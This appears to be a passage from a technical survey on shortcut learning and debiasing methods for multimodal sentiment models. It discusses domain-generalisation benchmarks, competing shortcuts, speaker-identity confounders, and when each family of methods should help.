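*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods for generalising to new environments, including invariant risk minimisation, on seven image datasets. Every method got the same networks and tuning effort, and none beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings without access to the new environment.

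Their datasets mostly vary features such as picture style or camera location, so the result doesn't rule out large gains when a strong shortcut is known and labelled. Group DRO, for example, raised accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group from 60% to 86%. Sentiment datasets are more like the datasets that vary style or location, because they contain many weak correlations that nobody has labelled.

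#### Fixing one shortcut and strengthening another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset of car pictures with two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. Methods designed to reduce reliance on one shortcut often made models rely more on the other. This happens because, when both cues predict the label and a method penalises the use of one, using the other becomes the easiest way to reduce the remaining error.

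The same could happen with speakers. A model could still use the title of the film Ben disliked after a method hides his face and voice, or use his face after a method discounts the title. A test that balances words would detect only its reliance on the title. GEAR's separate tests for words, sound and video are therefore a better design, although they don't test for speaker identity either.

CmIR's noise tests show that a method's advantage can depend on how closely the test noise matches the noise used in training. CmIR trains on features with Gaussian noise. When Mai and Han tested it on MOSI with Gaussian noise, its average Acc2 was 1.3 points above the best of three competing methods, but with other kinds of noise its lead fell to 0.5 points. On MOSEI, the lead fell only from 1.7 to 1.5 points, so the effect isn't consistent across datasets.

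### When each family of methods should help

Whether debiasing is worthwhile depends first on how likely the misleading link is to change. Suppose a method gains $g$ points when the link changes and loses $l$ points when it holds. It improves accuracy on average if the probability of a change is greater than

$$\frac{l}{g+l}.$$

In Landeiro and Culotta's experiments, back-door adjustment gained about 20 points under the largest shifts and lost up to 2 points when there was no shift. It would help on average if shifts that large had more than a 9% chance of occurring. For *RUBi*, which gained 8.7 points on VQA-CP v2 and lost 1.9 on the ordinary benchmark, that chance would have to exceed 18%. For LMH, which gained 12.9 and lost about 7, it would have to exceed 35%. The thresholds for *RUBi* and LMH are rough because of the retraining that Teney and colleagues criticise. Real shifts are usually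 smaller than those in benchmarks designed to be extreme, so there is less to gain and the thresholds are higher.

The table gives the conditions that follow from the methods' assumptions and from the results so far.

| Method | Should help when | Should do little when | May hurt when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing identity | Speakers are labelled, each has clips with both labels, and users are new | Other cues, such as film titles, carry the same link | Speakers differ in average sentiment and the method enforces full independence |
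| Averaging over speakers | Speakers are labelled and share the same cues | Each cue belongs to one speaker | The link between speaker and label still holds for users |
| Subtraction | The shortcut lies in one modality and its link reverses or weakens | The shortcut combines modalities | That modality carries real evidence |
| Weighting | The shortcut is unlabelled but has enough exceptions | Nearly every clip follows the shortcut | Easy clips are honestly easy, or hard clips have wrong labels |
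| Stable features | Several real environments share cues whose links vary | The environments differ only in added noise | A useful cue varies in meaning between environments |

#### Known and unknown confounders

If researchers know the confounder and have labelled it, they can balance the data, adjust for it or test for it directly. This is unusually easy with speaker identity, because datasets usually record who is speaking. If speakers differ only in average sentiment, the simplest remedy is to give each speaker's positive and negative clips equal total weight.

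If the confounder is unknown, a debiasing method has to rely on assumptions about which features are misleading, and a test for one known shortcut won't show whether those assumptions are right for other shortcuts.

#### The number of speakers

Speaker-based methods probably have the most room to help on datasets with more speakers than IEMOCAP, which has ten, but fewer than MOSEI, which has a thousand. Removing the features that distinguish only ten speakers may not help a model with a new speaker. When there are a thousand, ordinary training produces fewer accidental links between speaker and sentiment, so there is less to correct. Testing this would require varying the number of speakers while keeping the number of clips fixed.

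#### Cues that overlap between speakers

If Ben always wears glasses and Ana never does, neither adjustment nor conditional erasure can separate the effect of glasses from the effect of being Ben. Recording Ben without glasses, or adding cheerful people who wear them, would help.

#### New and returning users

Ignoring who is speaking suits new users better than returning ones, and many products serve both. Suppose a debiased model is 3 points more accurate than the ordinary model on new users and 5 points less accurate on returning users. It is more accurate overall only if more than 62.5% of the clips come from new users. A product that can recognise returning users could instead use the debiased model for new users and switch each user to a personal model once it has enough of their labelled clips.
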